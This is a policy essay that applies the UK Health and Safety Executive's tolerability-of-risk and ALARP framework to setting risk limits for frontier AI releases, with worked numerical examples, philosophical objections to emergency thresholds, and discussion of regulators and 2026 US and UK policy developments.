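In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). By HSE's definition, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but still expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

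| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the operator can reduce the risk, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action |

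HSE based these figures on risks people already faced. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death was about the most that any large group of workers, such as miners at the coalface, ordinarily accepted. HSE set the public's limit at a tenth of that, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home. For new nuclear power stations, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, partly because new designs could meet it.

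HSE combined a limit with balancing because it saw faults in using either alone. Regulators who rely only on limits tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and the resulting precautions can cost far more than they are worth. Cost-benefit analysis alone sets no upper bound on risk, although society regards some dangers as unacceptable however unlikely they are.

Some rules allow exceptions even to the upper limit. HSE allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue if there are "exceptional reasons", such as when emergency crews take extreme risks for a short time to save lives. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, describes a similar exception for nuclear plants. For most of the regulator's upper levels, a plant that exceeds the level may keep running if the operator has no reasonable way to reduce the risk at once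 and has a clear plan to do so soon. The exception doesn't cover the legal limits on radiation doses.

HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit for workers. Most of the system's effect therefore comes from the duty to reduce risks that are already under the limit.

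### What counts as gross disproportion

That duty depends on a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of the case, an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

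An ordinary cost-benefit test requires a safeguard only if it is worth more than it costs. The Edwards test, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, requires a safeguard unless it costs grossly more than it is worth. There is no official ratio of cost to benefit that counts as gross, but HSE reports that, as a rule of thumb, nuclear inspectors have started from a ratio of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE also ignores whether a particular company can afford the safeguard.

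The test compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes. It doesn't cover whether the activity is worth doing, and HSE wrote in the 1992 version of its nuclear document that it was for "Parliament and the public" to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. The international rules on radiation include a separate requirement that the activity be worth doing. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, under these rules a practice must do more good than harm, operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and nobody's dose may exceed a fixed limit. Rules like these combine benefit balancing with a red line, and an activity has to satisfy both.

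### The combined rule applied to an AI model

The model in the earlier example saves 5,000 lives a year and has a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The upper limit is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the company values each death avoided at $10 million, the figure the US government uses, and must add any safeguard that costs up to ten times what it is worth. The company has three safeguards available, whose costs and effects are invented for this example.

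| Safeguard, in the order added | Yearly cost | Risk before and after | Value of the expected deaths avoided | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better filters | $2 billion | 3 to 0.8 in 10,000 | $22 billion | 0.09 |
| Monitoring of accounts | $3 billion | 0.8 to 0.6 in 10,000 | $2 billion | 1.5 |
| Vetting of every user | $30 billion | 0.6 to 0.5 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 30 |

The filters bring the model under the limit, so a red line requires nothing more. Comparative balancing also requires only the filters, because monitoring costs more than it is worth. The combined rule requires monitoring in addition to the filters, since 1.5 is well below 10, but it does not require vetting every user.

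Now suppose that the filters don't work. The other two safeguards can't bring the risk below 2.7 in 10,000, so the red line and the combined rule both forbid release. Balancing allows it, because the model still prevents more deaths than it is expected to cause.

| Rule | Result if the filters work | Result if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Simple balancing | Allows release even without safeguards | Allows release at 3 in 10,000 |
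| Comparative balancing | Release at 0.8 in 10,000 | Release at 3 in 10,000 |
| Red line alone | Release at 0.8 in 10,000 or less | No release |
| Limit with gross disproportion below it | Release at 0.6 in 10,000 | No release |

The combined rule is stricter than a red line alone whenever the company can reasonably reduce risk below the limit. It is stricter than balancing alone when a very useful model is also very dangerous. If it includes a separate test of benefit, it also rejects the nearly useless model that a red line alone would allow.

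Under a rule of this kind, a tiny fall in estimated risk at the limit can still turn a prohibition into permission. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reduces this problem by requiring operators to accept safety costs further out of proportion to the benefit as the risk grows, so an operator just under the limit has to spend much more on safety than one far below it. A company would therefore gain less by lowering its risk estimate to get under the limit.

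The duty to add safeguards also depends less on estimates of the total risk, which are the weakest part of any rule for AI. HSE normally starts from good practice, the precautions it has already accepted as adequate, and expects operators to match them "irrespective of specific risk estimates". An AI regulator could likewise require the best affordable filters without knowing whether the remaining risk was 0.5 or 5 in 10,000, and would need that number only to apply the upper limit. But good practice takes time to develop, and companies have none to copy if safeguards are inadequate across the whole industry.

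Some risks are too large for the gross disproportion test to handle alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that even a negligible chance of human extinction can look infinitely severe, and suggests that ALARP eases the problem. ALARP does so only if someone first gives extinction a finite value. If the harm were infinite, no safeguard could cost grossly more than it was worth, and the company would have to keep adding safeguards until it ran out of money.

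### Numerical limits for AI

Few researchers have proposed a number for the upper limit. Raman and colleagues want thresholds with generous safety margins but explicitly decline to give definitive likelihoods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, scores one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance. It says the company should state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, but lets the company choose the figures.

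Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is an exception. In comments published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in December 2025, he asked companies to prove they could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate that risk before they build superintelligence, as physicists did before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about 3 in a million. The figure seems to have been his personal judgement.

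HSE's published criteria offer another way to derive a limit, but they give very different answers. If each member of the public may face a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, a catastrophe that would kill 1 person in 800 could have a yearly chance of 8%, which is far too high.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents with many victims. An accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. If the limit falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, it is 1 in a billion a year for 10 million deaths.

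| Basis | Yearly limit | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for each member of the public | 8 in 100 | 10 million deaths |
| The limit in the worked example | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million deaths |
| Russell's comparison with nuclear reactors | 1 in 100 million | Loss of control of AI |
| HSE's criterion for accidents with many victims, scaled up | 1 in a billion | 10 million deaths |

The last figure is probably too strict. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, and a chemical works serves far fewer people than a frontier model. Still, the figure suggests that a limit of 1 in 10,000 would be extremely permissive by the standards of other industries. In 1988 HSE suggested that 1 in 10,000 was just tolerable for a "considerable accident" at any reactor in a nuclear programme, but it had in mind an accident that killed hundreds of people.

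That limit on a whole programme was a kind of risk budget for an industry. HSE replaced it with a limit for each plant in the 1992 revision, because competing companies would propose reactors one at a time, nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and the right total depended on how much society valued nuclear power. AI regulators would face the same difficulties, and AI designs change much faster.

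Any of these numbers would also be hard to apply to AI. HSE could observe which risks miners and drivers accepted, and inspectors had decades of accidents to learn from. Jackson and colleagues report that experts haven't agreed on what state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI involves. If nobody can tell a risk of 1 in a billion from a risk of 1 in a thousand, a company can't test whether it meets a limit of 1 in a billion, although it could still use the limit to see that its evidence is far from good enough.

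### Limits that give way in an emergency

Some moral philosophers defend threshold deontology, the view that certain acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm, but become permissible when enough is at stake. Michael Moore, who defends this view in *Placing Blame* (1997), thinks it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save a few others, but not if the alternative is a sufficiently terrible disaster.

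A company could adopt a similar rule for its red line, allowing a release that exceeds the limit only if it would prevent at least 100,000 more deaths than it is expected to cause. The model that saves 5,000 lives and causes 3,000 expected deaths would still be forbidden, even if it saved 50,000. Ordinary benefits would never justify exceeding the limit, however many products the model improved. But if the model could prevent 500,000 deaths in an emergency such as a pandemic, the company could release it.

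Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) objects that any such cut-off is arbitrary. If an act is permitted to save 100,000 lives but not 99,999, one extra person in danger makes a forbidden act permissible, although nothing else about it has changed. The cut-off can also create a perverse incentive, since someone just short of it could make the act permissible by putting one more person in danger.

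Moore answers that the boundary is vague, like the number of stones needed to make a heap, but that clear cases exist on both sides. That is a fair reply about morality, but a company needs a policy its staff can apply. Another reply is to let the required benefit rise gradually with the seriousness of the wrong. This removes the jump, but it is still benefit balancing with heavy weights on harm, and it brings back the open-ended calculation that a red line was meant to prevent. A rule that outsiders can check has to be somewhat arbitrary.

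Alexander's point about incentives is more serious for AI. A developer that wants to exceed its limit has a reason to exaggerate the emergency, particularly if the emergency is a rival's dangerous model that outsiders can't inspect. Under the emergency exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company itself would have decided whether there was an emergency. An emergency clause is therefore safer if the party that benefits from it can't invoke it.

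### Who may set or lift the limit

A company's executives know the most about its models and can act fastest, but they also have the most to gain from a release. A board can overrule them, although its members normally answer to the same shareholders. An outside evaluator has less of a stake and can embarrass the company, but can't block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, and that the regulator might have a veto.

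HSE thought that "the people who have to bear the risks" should decide which risks are tolerable, with experts advising them. Applied to AI, this would mean that elected representatives set the limit and decide when to lift it, a regulator checks whether a model meets it, and companies propose safeguards and prove that they work. A company could still choose a stricter limit, as Amodei did with Anthropic's voluntary delay.

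The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, requires internal safety teams and outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had until 31 December to hire the auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. An auditor can reveal that a company has ignored its own limit. But the accord is voluntary, so a critical audit wouldn't by itself make a release illegal, and the company would still decide how to respond.

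Three proposals in Congress would go further by letting the government block dangerous models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. None was law on 4 December, when the AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
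| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would shift the burden of proof the most, because a company that needs approval can't release a model while the evidence is unclear, whereas a regulator that can only block models has to act first. Without binding standards, as in the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to decide case by case what was too dangerous, and a company could argue each time that its model's benefits deserved more weight. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering development as well as release, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

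### Regulators under pressure

Britain's nuclear rules show how a government's own reasons for wanting a technology built can affect a regulator. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that ALARP had become a "ratchet" that required ever lower risks for little benefit. One reactor developer added expensive filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The taskforce wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test that would also consider whether a safeguard might prevent a desirable activity.

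The government partly agreed. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to give the industry's current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, an objective to advance growth, climate and national security goals. The regulator would then have to consider benefits that it had previously left to politicians. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex accuse the government of downplaying safety risks and denying that there are any trade-offs.

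The regulators began to adapt before the new definitions were ready. In mid-September they told ministers how they were speeding up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). Two weeks later, Wangmo reported that some of the government's promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late (*Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026).

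But the government left the legal dose limits and the three-region framework alone. The pressure was on the duty to reduce risk below the limits, which causes most of the costs. This is mildly encouraging for people who want an upper limit on AI risk, but a limit that rarely stops anyone is easy to leave in place. A limit that blocked a company's most profitable model would attract far more lobbying.

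The reactor filters illustrate the opposite danger, which is that officials may demand too much because they take the blame for an accident but get little credit for a useful product. A government with the power to block models could also use it for purposes unrelated to safety. The Trump administration had already tried to keep Anthropic out of defence supply chains after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

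Law can partly protect a regulator from interference. When HSE licensed Britain's reactors, it answered to a commission that included industry representatives, but a statute barred the commission from giving it instructions on particular cases. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. All three AI proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.
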